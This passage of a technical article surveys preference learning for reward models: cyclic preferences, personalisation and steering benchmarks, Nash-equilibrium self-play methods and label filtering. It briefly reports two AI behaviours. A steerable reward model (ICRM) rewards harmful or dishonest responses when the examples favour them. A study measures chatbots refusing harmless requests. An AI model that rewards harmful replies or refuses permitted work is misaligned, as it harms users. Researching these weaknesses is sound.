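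Another option is to collect richer answers. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue that binary choices can mix the preferences of different groups so that nobody can separate them without further assumptions, and they recommend ternary or other richer feedback. If each judge ranked all three replies, the three groups would be visible, because only three of the six possible rankings would occur. But rankings would hide the cycles of a judge who compares each pair of replies by the feature on which they differ most.

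### Response times and the strength of a preference

Even when the data record who made each choice, a reward model still has to predict the choices of new people. Some models do this without retraining, using examples of the new person's past choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that this cannot work reliably for people with unfamiliar preferences if the examples contain only binary choices.

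They analyse a very simple transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The model summarises the examples by multiplying each choice (+1 or −1) by the feature differences between the two options and averaging the results. It then multiplies this summary by a matrix that stays fixed after training to get the person's feature weights.

Suppose there is a single feature, and the options always differ by one point on it. A person whose weight on it is 1 has a summary of 0.46. Someone with a weight of 3 has a summary of 0.91, only about twice as large, because their choices are already nearly certain. However many examples there are, a multiplier that is right for the first person gives the second a weight of 2.0 instead of 3, and predicts that they pick the better option 88% of the time when the true rate is 95%.

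Sun and colleagues call adaptation from binary labels fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only this simple network. In their set-up, each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with known features, so an ordinary logistic regression on enough of the new person's choices would find the right weights.

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times can make up for the weakness. Sun and colleagues use a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the utility gap, plus random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. With suitable units, this gives

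utility gap = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time).

For a gap of 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23. For a gap of 3, the average choice is 0.91 and the average time is 0.15. The formula gives the correct gap in both cases, so a fixed matrix is now enough.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea with the simple network and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The simulated results are accuracy percentages.

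| Network and input | People like those in training | People with new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, choices only | 93.6 | 78.3 |
| Simple network, with response times | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2, with response times | 90.5 | 87.5 |

Response times greatly improved accuracy on new preferences but slightly reduced it on familiar ones. In real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy for new people from 58.1% to 60.5% with four example choices, and from 63.1% to 70.5% with sixteen.

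The formula needs averages, so the method pools several people who share the same preferences. When the context is hidden, nobody knows which people to pool, and pooling the wrong ones brings back the old error. In the earlier example, where x leads by 3.3 in one context and trails by 2 and 1 in the others, the pooled choices and times give an estimated gap of −0.26, although x leads by 0.1 on average. Response times are also hard to measure reliably, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. With long chatbot replies, people would probably spend much of that time reading.

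### People who differ in only a few ways

If the data record something about each person, a model can learn how preferences vary with it. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the utility

u(x; c) = cᵀΘφ(x),

where c is a list of facts about the person, such as age and education, φ(x) lists the features of the prompt and reply, and the matrix Θ says how much each fact changes the weight of each feature. A five-year-old and a scientist who both ask what a star is can then get different answers.

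A full matrix has too many entries to learn from limited data: with 20 facts per person and 4,096 features, Θ has 81,920. Lee and colleagues assume that people differ in only a few underlying ways, such as how much detail they want. If there are r of these, Θ has rank r and takes roughly (20 + 4,096) × r numbers to describe, or 8,232 for r = 2. That is about a tenth as many, and their bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks by about the square root of that ratio, to a third of its size. The fitting problem is not convex, but they report that their method came closer to the best policy than earlier methods, both in simulations and on PersonalLLM, a benchmark for personalised replies.

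This addresses differences between people whose details are recorded. If a dataset contains only anonymous identifiers, a model could learn the list c from each person's choices, much as GPT-4 Turbo inferred written profiles, but it would need many choices per person. The formula resembles the learned term for the rival option, with the person in place of the rival. Like a written profile, it can therefore explain a cycle that comes from pooling different people's choices, but not a cycle within one person's choices.

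## Whether fitted models follow a change in the user's priorities

A reward model can predict someone's choices well and still fail when that person's priorities change. How badly it fails depends on what has changed and on whether anyone tells the system. The table separates four tests that are often grouped together as steering or personalisation. It assumes that each user in the training data cared about accuracy, warmth or brevity.

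| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New options | Only the replies | A user who wants accuracy judges replies to a new prompt |
| New mix | The weights on known priorities | A user wants accuracy and warmth in equal measure |
| New priority | What counts at all | A user wants replies that cite their sources |
| Unannounced change | The user's priority, partway through use | A user who wanted accuracy now reads on a phone and wants brevity, but doesn't say so |

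A model that has learned each feature's value separately can handle a new mix of priorities by adding up the values with new weights. Replies A, B and C from the earlier example score 3, 0 and 1 on accuracy and 1, 3 and 0 on warmth. For a user who weights both features at ½, the replies have utilities of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The model can therefore predict that this user picks A over B 62% of the time, even if no one with those weights has compared any replies.

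If the user adopts a priority that the model has no feature for, the model can fit the existing replies exactly and still mispredict choices involving new ones. Suppose a user cares only about whether a reply cites its sources, which adds 3 points of utility, and only B cites them. Weights of −0.32 on accuracy, 0.96 on warmth and 0.11 on brevity reproduce this user's utilities exactly, with 3 for B and 0 for A and C, but they describe someone who likes warmth and mildly dislikes accuracy. Now add a reply that cites its sources and scores 3 on accuracy and 0 on the other two features. The user will pick it over A 95% of the time, but the model predicts 28%. More data cannot fix this, because every set of weights predicts 50% when two replies have the same accuracy, warmth and brevity and only one cites its sources.

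A language model that reads the priority as text is more likely to follow a new one, because it may already be able to recognize, for example, when a response cites a source. Checking this requires a test with priorities that were absent from training.

### New options under a known priority

Wang and colleagues predicted which response simulated users would choose in new pairs. Their method stores a user's past comparisons as a small change to the reward model's weights. In two of their datasets, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, each user judges responses by particular qualities. In the third, PersonalLLM, each user is a different combination of existing reward models. The table gives accuracy in percent for reward models built on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model.

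| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 49.9 | 58.5 | 50.0 |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 51.9 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning a few weights for each user | 70.7 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 74.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |

On UF-P-2, a model without information about the user does no better than chance, so the 74.5% accuracy depends entirely on the user's history. On UF-P-4, the history adds only about six points. Models of this size are far from solving even this test, in which the user's tastes never change.

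Comparisons from real people in several known contexts are scarcer. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) reports such comparisons from nine adults wearing powered exoskeletons that assist the ankle during walking or the elbow during lifting. After trying each setting, participants rated it and compared it with the previous one. The context was the walking speed for the ankle device, and the load and the number of tiring lifts the participant had just done for the elbow device.

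The model learns one utility u(x; c) for each person across all settings x and contexts c. A judgment's influence on a prediction depends on the similarity of their settings multiplied by the similarity of their contexts. In the paper's simulations with five evenly spaced contexts, neighbouring contexts had a similarity of 0.88, and the two extremes had a similarity of 0.14. A judgment at one walking speed therefore informs predictions at the next speed up, but less than a judgment made at that speed would.

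They compared this with fitting each context separately and with ignoring the context. The next table shows the loss per held-out comparison with five trials from each context. Participants could also report a tie, so assigning equal probability to all three answers would give a loss of 1.099.

| Model | Ankle | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each context | 0.850 | 1.019 |
| One model that ignores the context | 0.860 | 0.983 |
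| One model that shares data between similar contexts | 0.810 | 1.006 |

Sharing clearly helped for the ankle. For the elbow, the model that ignored the context predicted best, but none of the three models did much better than guessing.

Baek and colleagues ran simulations that varied how smoothly preferences changed from one context to the next. Compared with fitting separate models, sharing across contexts raised the correlation between estimated and true utilities by 0.122 when preferences changed smoothly, but lowered it by 0.123 when the contexts were unrelated. A person who switches from wanting accuracy to wanting brevity may be closer to the second case. We can't tell from the human data, because every prediction used at least two trials from the target context. The data show how well the model predicts new settings in contexts the person has already experienced, but not how well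 it predicts choices in a context the person has never tried.

### New mixes of known priorities

*EVALUESTEER* tests mixes of value and style preferences using 288 imaginary users, who combine 18 sets of values from real World Values Survey respondents with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as concise or verbose and warm or cold. GPT-4o wrote answers with contrasting values to 24 questions and rewrote them in different styles. The labels follow a rule, so if a user's profile puts values before style, the answer with the matching values is correct whatever its style. Human reviewers judged 98.6% of the samples they checked to be valid.

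Supplying the full profile raised the best model's accuracy from 42% to about 75%. A full profile contains around 200 statements about values and four about style, most of them irrelevant to the question. With only the relevant statements, accuracy rose above 99%, though this figure is high partly because the benchmark includes only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given just those statements. The gap still suggests that models have more trouble finding the relevant preference than applying it.

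In a further comparison, values and style conflicted, and the models weren't told which the user put first. All six models favoured the user's preferred style over the user's values, by 33 percentage points on average. The bias remained when the profile had four statements of each kind, so it wasn't just because values otherwise took up much more of the profile. A system with this default will often be wrong about users who put values first but don't say so.

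Examples can also convey a user's mix of priorities. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* describes ICRM, a reward model that takes a set of example comparisons and then gives each new response a utility, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and a confidence score for that prediction.

A penalty during training makes ICRM's predictions less confident when it has few examples. In the main setting, the loss for an observed choice is lowest at a predicted probability of 92% after one example and 99.4% after sixteen. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%.

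One test of ICRM mixed examples of harmless requests that a chatbot should answer with examples of harmful requests that it should refuse. As the share of harmless requests rose, the model gradually became more accurate about when to answer and less accurate about when to refuse.

Another test reversed a share of the example labels and checked whether the model reversed its predictions on the same share of new pairs. The new pairs were moral dilemmas from an existing dataset. The two shares differed by 9.9 percentage points on average with 8 examples and by 7.6 with 64.

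ICRM's low error on this measure shows that it responds to the mix of examples, not that it predicts anyone's choices better. A model that reversed half its predictions regardless of the examples would be off by 27 points on average, and one that always followed the majority of the examples would be off by 18, still much worse than ICRM. Yet following the majority can predict choices more accurately. If 30% of a user's answers go the other way at random, a model that follows the majority is right 70% of the time, while one that randomly reverses 30% of its predictions is right only 58% of the time.

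A comparison on different data does support the penalty. With 32 examples, the error was 10 points for ICRM and 26 points for a model trained on the same examples with the Bradley–Terry loss. A model that ignored the mix would also have an error of about 26 points.

### Reversed preferences

A complete reversal of taste is easier to represent than a new priority because it only needs a negative weight on a known feature. Testing a model on a reversal is also a good way to check that it uses the labels on its examples and not just their topics.

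ICRM's accuracy on reversed labels was as high as 89%, even when the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses. This is a hazard because whoever supplies the examples decides what the model rewards. The flexibility also comes with lower accuracy when there are few examples. On RM-Bench, a standard benchmark of response quality, ICRM scored 60.5% with one example and 70.8% with 64, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 70.2% without any.

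When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels, their method flipped 78% of its originally correct predictions, compared with 14% for models that read the comparisons in the prompt. Answering at random after the reversal would have flipped 50%.

The remaining 22% follow from how the method works. Let M be the lead that the shared reward model gives x over y without any of the user's comparisons, and let D be the change that those comparisons cause. The predicted lead for that user is M + D. Reversing every label turns D into −D, so the lead becomes M − D. If M is 0.5 and D is 1, the lead goes from 1.5 to −0.5 and the prediction flips. If D is 0.3, the lead goes from 0.8 to 0.2 and the prediction stays the same. When the shared model gives x a large lead, a few past comparisons cannot reverse the prediction. Wang and colleagues prove the relationship for a single block of the network, so it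 may hold only approximately for a full model.

ICRM also gets its examples in the prompt, so its success seems to conflict with the 14% result. But ICRM has 3 or 4 billion parameters, compared with 0.5 or 1 billion for the other paper's models, and it was trained on different data with a different loss. No test common to both papers shows which of these differences matters.

Few people reverse all their preferences at once. If a user switches from prioritizing accuracy to prioritizing brevity, a model should reverse its predictions that A beats B and that A beats C. It should still predict that C beats B, because C is both more accurate and shorter than B. A model that passes the reversal test could still get this wrong.

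### Priorities missing from the training data

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, wrote 200 principles by hand, such as a preference for clear, concise language without jargon. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, as a reward model on 150 of the principles and kept the other 50 for testing. The model takes a principle, a prompt and several responses, generates written reasoning, and then scores and ranks the responses.

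To produce the labels, four large language models each ranked the responses to a prompt under a given principle, and an algorithm kept the longest ranking in which at least three of the four agreed on the order of every pair. The test data include only rankings that two human reviewers both accepted.

| Model | Accuracy on pairs under unseen principles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
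| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| Best ordinary reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Trained to imitate the labels directly | 62.3% |

RewardAnything trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, giving the model partial credit for rankings close to the right one. This raised its accuracy by 10.6 points on principles that it had not seen. Training the model to copy the correct output instead made it worse than no training, which Yu and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

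The comparison with GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret, because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were on the panel that set the labels. RewardAnything also learned from labels made in a similar way, so its accuracy partly measures agreement with those models.

RewardAnything gets 81.9% of the pairs right with the principle and 67.4% without it, so the principle adds about 14.5 points. The score without the principle is this high because some responses in the test are better under almost any principle. In the earlier reversal data, a model that ignored the context got only half of the pairs right.

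It is also unclear how new the 50 test principles were. They came from the same writers as the training principles and fall into the same five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. A model that has learned to reward concise answers and penalise technical terms has already learned most of a principle against jargon. Some of the test principles may therefore only combine priorities the model learned in training.

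Yu and colleagues also tried a longer principle from outside the set of 200, which was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and not refuse harmless requests. They used RewardAnything with this principle to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts, without new preference labels. After training, the model refused harmless requests slightly less often and refused harmful ones more constructively. This is a more demanding test of a new priority, but it covers only one principle.

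### Changes that nobody announces

Users rarely write a new principle when their circumstances change, so a chatbot that remembers their preferences may have to work out when one doesn't apply. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the remembered preference and the user's request are the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation.

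In one pair, the user refuses any coffee that isn't single-origin and poured by hand, and wants advice on what to buy from a stall at a market. The system should recommend the hand-poured coffee if the user's wristband has enough credit for it, and the self-serve urn if the credit covers only that. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations when it was given four prepared replies. When it wrote its own answer for the low-credit situation, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee from another shop later.

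Eight recent models showed the same pattern across the dataset. The next table gives the success rates of four of them, in percent. A model succeeds on a pair when it handles both situations correctly. Choosing at random among the four prepared replies would succeed 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Success when choosing a reply | Success when writing an answer | Written answers use the preference in both situations |
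|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

The scoring rules for the two tasks differ, so the size of the gap between their scores is uncertain. For written answers, Lu and colleagues dropped every pair in which the model hedged, for instance by recommending one thing if the user was alone and another if they had company, though a real user might be satisfied with such an answer. Language models also did most of the evaluation. GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash checked them and judged the written answers. Two people reviewed 200 pairs and almost always agreed, but they saw revised versions of the situations, not those in the main test.

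Telling GPT-6 Astra that a preference can be true without being applicable raised its success at writing answers only from 17.9% to 26.8%. Filtering out irrelevant memories could not work, because a classifier marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. A taste in coffee is relevant to a question about coffee whether or not the user can afford it. The system needs something like the kitchen robot's calibrated features, which remove a feature's effect when the situation makes it unimportant.

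PairPref only partly tests unannounced changes in priorities. The user never says to ignore the preference but does describe the situation, and the two situations appear in separate conversations. None of the experiments in this section changes a user's priorities mid-session and measures how long the model takes to adjust.

Baek and colleagues suspect that feeling strong assistance at a bad moment in the stride put some participants off it. To handle such changes, they suggest giving less weight to older observations, and they cite existing methods for preferences that vary over time. Wang and colleagues leave evolving preferences to future work. According to Lu and colleagues, an earlier benchmark called PersonaMem tracks changing user profiles but, unlike PairPref, doesn't hold the preference and the request fixed.

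Discounting old comparisons helps a model follow a change in the user's priorities faster, but makes its estimates less precise. Suppose each new comparison multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9. After a sudden change of taste, the new comparisons outweigh the old ones after 7 judgments. But the effective sample always stays small, so the model's estimate of a 50% win rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. With a multiplier of 0.98, the standard error falls to 5 points, but it takes 35 new comparisons to outweigh the old ones. Without discounting, a user who has already made 200 comparisons would have to make more than 200 new ones to outweigh them.

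### Cycles and changed priorities together

No study appears to have tested cyclic preferences and changed priorities on the same data. GPM reached 100% accuracy on cyclic datasets, but it was never given the criterion behind each label, so we cannot tell from these results whether it follows a new one. The six studies of changed priorities do not test cyclic preferences, because either their labels follow a ranking or the people and models that produced the labels did not make the comparisons that would complete a cycle.

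| Study | Source of the labels | Tests covered | Comparisons and cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated users | New options, reversal | Isolated pairs |
| Baek and colleagues | People | New options in known contexts | Mostly consecutive settings |
| *EVALUESTEER* | A rule applied to user profiles | New mix | All pairs of four answers, with labels that follow a ranking |
| *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* | Existing datasets, with some labels reversed by rule | New mix, reversal | Isolated pairs |
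| Yu and colleagues | Four language models, with test labels checked by people | New priority | One agreed ranking per prompt and principle |
| Lu and colleagues | Language models, with a sample checked by people | Known preference in a new situation | One choice among four replies |

The exoskeleton data come closest, because real people made repeated comparisons in several contexts. But in the ankle study, participants compared each of the 101 settings only with its neighbours in the sequence, so the direct comparisons within a context form a chain and cannot form a cycle. Participants also had to repeat any answer that contradicted their ratings until the conflict disappeared. This is reasonable when fitting a device, but it removes some of the evidence needed to study cycles.

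*EVALUESTEER* already has data that could be used to answer part of this question. For each user and prompt, it compares every pair of four answers, which gives six comparisons. The language models that judged these pairs can make cyclic choices, even though the correct labels cannot form a cycle. Counting the cycles under different stated priorities would need no new labels, but the results would describe AI judges, not people.

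In a test with people, participants should compare all three pairs among three replies, several times each, under more than one priority. The replies could have features arranged like those of A, B and C, which makes a cycle likely. Suppose a participant decides each pair by the feature with the largest weighted difference. With equal weights, this person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the researchers then ask the participant to count accuracy double, the weighted difference between C and A is 4 points for accuracy and 3 for brevity, so the person picks A and the cycle disappears.

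The next table compares this participant's new choices with the predictions of two models. The first has learned the original cycle but does not take the priority as an input. The second gives each reply a single score by multiplying each feature by its new weight and adding the results.

| Choice | Participant | Pair score without the priority | One score per reply and priority |
|---|---|---|---|
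| A over B | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |
| B over C | 95% | 95% | 27% |
| C over A | 2% | 95% | 12% |

Both models predict two of the three majorities correctly, so their average accuracy is the same, but they fail on different pairs. Only a utility that depends on both the rival and the priority can match all three majorities. The experiment would also test whether priorities affect what people notice. If salience depended only on the unweighted differences, as in Bower and Balzano's model, people would still choose between C and A by brevity, and the cycle would remain under the new instruction.

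The researchers could fit each model to choices made under some priorities and then test it on new prompts, a new mix of weights, and a priority missing from the training data, such as citing sources. In a fourth test, they would change the participants' instructions halfway through a session without giving the model the new instructions.

Detecting a change in priorities requires repeated pairs, because a stable cycle can look like one. A participant who picks A over B on accuracy, B over C on warmth and C over A on brevity seems to have changed priorities twice. Asking about A and B again separates the two explanations, because someone with a stable cycle will still pick A, while someone who now cares only about brevity will usually pick B.

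Such a study would demand a lot from each participant. Judging three pairs five times under each of four priorities would take 60 judgments per prompt, or 600 for ten prompts. That is three times as many as Tversky's subjects made of his main gambles, and chatbot replies take much longer to read than gambles.

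## What to choose when the preference model cycles

A chatbot has to send one reply even if its preference model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Comparing the replies one after another and keeping the winner each time does produce an answer, but it depends on the order, because the last reply added to the comparison always wins. For example, if A is compared with B first, A wins and then loses to C.

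### Five rules for three replies

Several rules avoid this problem. The table applies them to the three replies scored on accuracy, warmth and brevity, with each preference in the cycle at 95%.

| Rule | What the system needs to know | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the context and maximise | The user's current priority and each reply's utility under it | A for accuracy, B for warmth, C for brevity |
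| Average utility over contexts | Utilities under every priority, on a common scale, and how likely each priority is | Tie if all three are equally likely |
| Borda count | Win rates and a set of rivals to average over | Tie |
| Assumed true ranking | The replies' features and a theory of how judgments distort the ranking | Tie, because each reply's scores add up to 4 |
| Random mix that no rival beats more than half the time | The win rate for every pair | One third each |

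Fixing the context serves the user best if the system has the right one. Averaging can be used when the priority is uncertain, but the result depends on the scale of the utilities. If accuracy has a probability of ½ and the other two priorities ¼ each, the averages are 1.75 for A, 1.25 for C and 1 for B. Tripling all the warmth scores would put B first. This scale can be inferred from comparisons only by how consistently people choose, so a priority that people apply more consistently gets more weight.

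Borda count needs no contexts, but its result depends on the set of rivals, so adding a near-duplicate can change the winner. Suppose the chatbot also generates B′, a light rewording of B that ties with it. A now beats two of its three rivals, so its average win rate rises to 65% and it comes first, while B and B′ stay at 50% and C falls to 35%. Under the random mix, B and B′ would split B's one-third probability.

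### The random mix as a game

Suppose two players each submit a reply without seeing the other's, and a judge picks the winner. A player who always submits A loses 95% of the time to an opponent who submits C. A player who picks each reply a third of the time wins half the games whatever the opponent does. If both players use this mix, neither can do better by changing strategy, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

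*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls such a mix a minimax winner. One always exists because the game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss.

The shares are unequal when the win rates in the cycle differ. In a cycle of three, each reply's share is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%, these distances are 10 percentage points for A, 20 for B and 40 for C.

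| Policy | Strongest rival | How often the rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 70% |
| Always B | A | 90% |
| Always C | B | 60% |
| A 14%, B 29%, C 57% | None | 50% |

Borda count ranks A first, with an average win rate of 60%, but the equilibrium uses A least. A's high average comes from its wins over B, which the equilibrium uses only 29% of the time. If the system must always send the same reply, C has the smallest worst-case loss.

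When one option beats every other, the equilibrium always picks it. In the chatbot votes, it would put all the weight on GPT-4, despite the cycle among three weak models. In the earlier example of F, G and H, the equilibrium picks F, which also has the highest average utility, while Borda count picks G.

The equilibrium can still neglect minorities. If 51% of users prefer x to y, it always chooses x, however much y matters to the other 49%. A chatbot that followed it would leave out the Pell Grant if most students slightly preferred not to read about it. Swamy and colleagues criticise reward models because a tiny error can make a policy serve only one of two equally large groups. The same error in an estimated win rate would have the same effect on the equilibrium.

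A random mix also works less well than choosing a reply based on the context. If the cycle comes from pooling three equal groups with different favourites, as in Condorcet's paradox, the mix gives each user their favourite reply a third of the time, while a system that is given the user's group can provide it every time.

### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

A language model can produce too many replies to list in a table, so it must be trained toward the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues proposed Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which trains in rounds like the self-play used with GPM and HRC. A reply's reward is its average chance of beating other replies from the current policy. In the simplest version, each round multiplies each reply's probability by e^(η × reward), where η sets the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The rewards then change because the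 competing replies come from the new policy.

Suppose the preference model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with 95% probability, and a policy gives reply A half the time and B and C a quarter each. The rewards are 0.50 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.61 for C. C's reward is highest because it beats A, the most common reply. With η = 1, the shares become 50% for A, 22% for B and 28% for C. Once C is more common than A, B starts to gain, and then A gains as B becomes more common.

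The policy can therefore keep cycling. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium. The error generally shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, but it shrinks faster if one option clearly beats all the others.

Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which is often unstable and requires storing both. SPO trains only one, because the game is symmetric and two players who start with the same policy and follow the same update rule will stay identical.

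The practical version of SPO returns the single policy that does best on validation data instead of the average policy. This matters when preferences cycle, because a policy taken from one point on the circle may heavily favour one option.

### Tests on cyclic preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated tasks, not on language models. They compared it with training on a Bradley–Terry reward model that they kept updating as the policy changed.

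In one test, three simulated groups each had a consistent ranking of three options, but their pooled preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium for a range of group sizes. The policy trained on the reward model typically settled on a single option.

In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of its own, and within a slice, the run that ended further from the centre won. The rule favours no direction, so the equilibrium spreads the robot's end points evenly over all directions, away from the centre. During training, the end points traced full circles. This matches the equilibrium on average, but at any one time the policy seems to have favoured a particular direction.

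When preferences followed a known reward, SPO learned at least as efficiently as the reward-model method on many tasks. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some labels at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks. They attribute this to SPO having no learned model to average out the noise. Methods that preserve cycles can therefore also retain labeling errors.

### Later methods for language models

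Later methods often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which many image generators use. Each player maximises its win rate minus τ × KL(policy, starting model), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. If x beats y 60% of the time and the starting policy outputs each half the time, the equilibrium policy without a penalty always outputs x. With τ = 0.1, it outputs x 73% of the time and y, the minority's choice, 27% of the time.

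But the penalty also changes which game the policy solves. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method without the penalty. It proves that the latest policy, not just the average, converges to the original game's equilibrium if some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability. Standard iterative methods can also explore too little. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that their losses can grow exponentially with 1/τ as a result, and proposes a method that avoids this exponential growth by exploring deliberately.

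Some methods designed for cyclic preferences discard the cycles in their practical versions. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, a self-play method from 2024. In its practical version, a language model scores each candidate reply, from 0 to 6 in the re-implementation, and the method trains on pairs whose scores differ by enough. Because each reply has a single score, the labels for a prompt contain no cycles.

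Three rounds of training raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. In a separate set of runs, removing GPT-4o's replies from the candidates lowered the win rate by about 7 points. GPT-4o also rated the candidates and judged the final test, and each configuration ran only once. The gains may therefore come from a strong teacher and repeated training on fresh replies, and are not evidence that the method handles cycles. The self-play results of Huang and colleagues are also hard to attribute to the handling of cycles.

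A system can also compute the equilibrium when it answers, without retraining the language model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) describes one such method, Best-of-Nash. The language model generates N replies, a preference model compares every pair, and a standard optimisation program finds the equilibrium mix. The system then draws a reply from this mix. The next table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by another language model, with ties counted as half a win.

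| Dataset (100 prompts each) | One reply | Best-of-Nash with 64 replies |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% |

Picking the best of 64 replies with a good ordinary reward model would also beat sending one at random, so these gains do not depend on cycles. The method also takes a lot of compute, since 64 replies form 2,016 pairs per prompt.

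Hosseini and colleagues also bound how far the result can be from the true equilibrium. With three equally likely replies and a typical error of 5 percentage points in the preference model, the bound requires 45 samples and guarantees that no rival wins more than 72.5% of the time. The required number of samples and the possible error both grow as the rarest reply becomes less likely, so the bound guarantees nothing for long replies, where almost any exact wording is extremely improbable.

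### Repairing the labels instead

These methods are unnecessary if cycles are mistakes that a developer should correct before training. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show how well correcting labels can work. They collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million after a two-stage process.

In the first stage, people verified some labels by following a strict protocol, and language models labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-verified examples. The second stage was automatic. A pair stayed if its label agreed with the best reward model so far, and otherwise language models judged it again. Another check kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified data, and with either the language models or the best reward model.

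These filters tend to remove cycles, even though they don't check for them. If the reward model ranks three replies in the order A, B, C, a label that ranks C above A conflicts with its scores and goes back for another judgment. No cycle can pass the second check, because every label has to agree with a single reward model.

Liu and colleagues then trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in their comparison. An experimental version that was also trained on pairs from the discarded 14 million, with their labels reversed, averaged 88.6. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement over the initial model.

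This is good evidence that many inconsistent labels are errors, or at least that they hurt performance on benchmarks with a fixed right answer. It does not show that the removed cycles were errors, because these benchmarks do not test for cycles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded pairs may be useful, that they did not rigorously check the reversed pairs, and that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

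One reason to keep cycles is that they can reflect real differences between people or criteria. In the three-group cycle, reversing the preference for C over A leaves the ranking A, B, C, which only one of the groups holds. Reversing a different label would favour a different group. Swamy and colleagues want to preserve such disagreement, and *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) finds "nothing extraordinary" in intransitive choices when people evaluate the options differently at each step.

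Liu and colleagues' own process offers a way to test which side is right. In the first stage, language models wrote a guideline for judging each pair. If one guideline prioritizes accuracy and another prioritizes brevity, correct labels can form a cycle. A reward model given the guidelines could fit such a cycle without any labels being deleted. By contrast, a label that still conflicts with other judgments under the same guideline is more likely to be a mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest context-dependent training as future work.

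### The money pump

Even if a cycle accurately describes what someone prefers, acting on it may be irrational. Gustafsson gives the standard argument in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and you own A. You should be willing to swap A for C with a trader, and then C for B. Since you prefer A to B, you should also pay a small sum to swap B for A. You now have A again but less money, and the trader can repeat the swaps.

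Levy (2014) says in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that the money-pump argument first appeared in a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, in which a Mr. S. has cyclic preferences among academic posts with different ranks and salaries. An AI agent that pays for computing time could lose money the same way, even without a trader, by revising draft A into C, C into B and B back into A.

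One objection to money pumps is that a person who foresees the whole sequence of trades will refuse the first one. Philosophers have designed pumps that work on people who plan by reasoning backwards from the last trade. Such reasoning usually assumes that people trust themselves to choose rationally later, even after an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption with a pump in which the rational move at every step ends the trading.

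People who make a plan and stick to it are safe even from these pumps. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts this but argues that rationality does not require such resolve. It also questions whether being exploitable proves someone is irrational.

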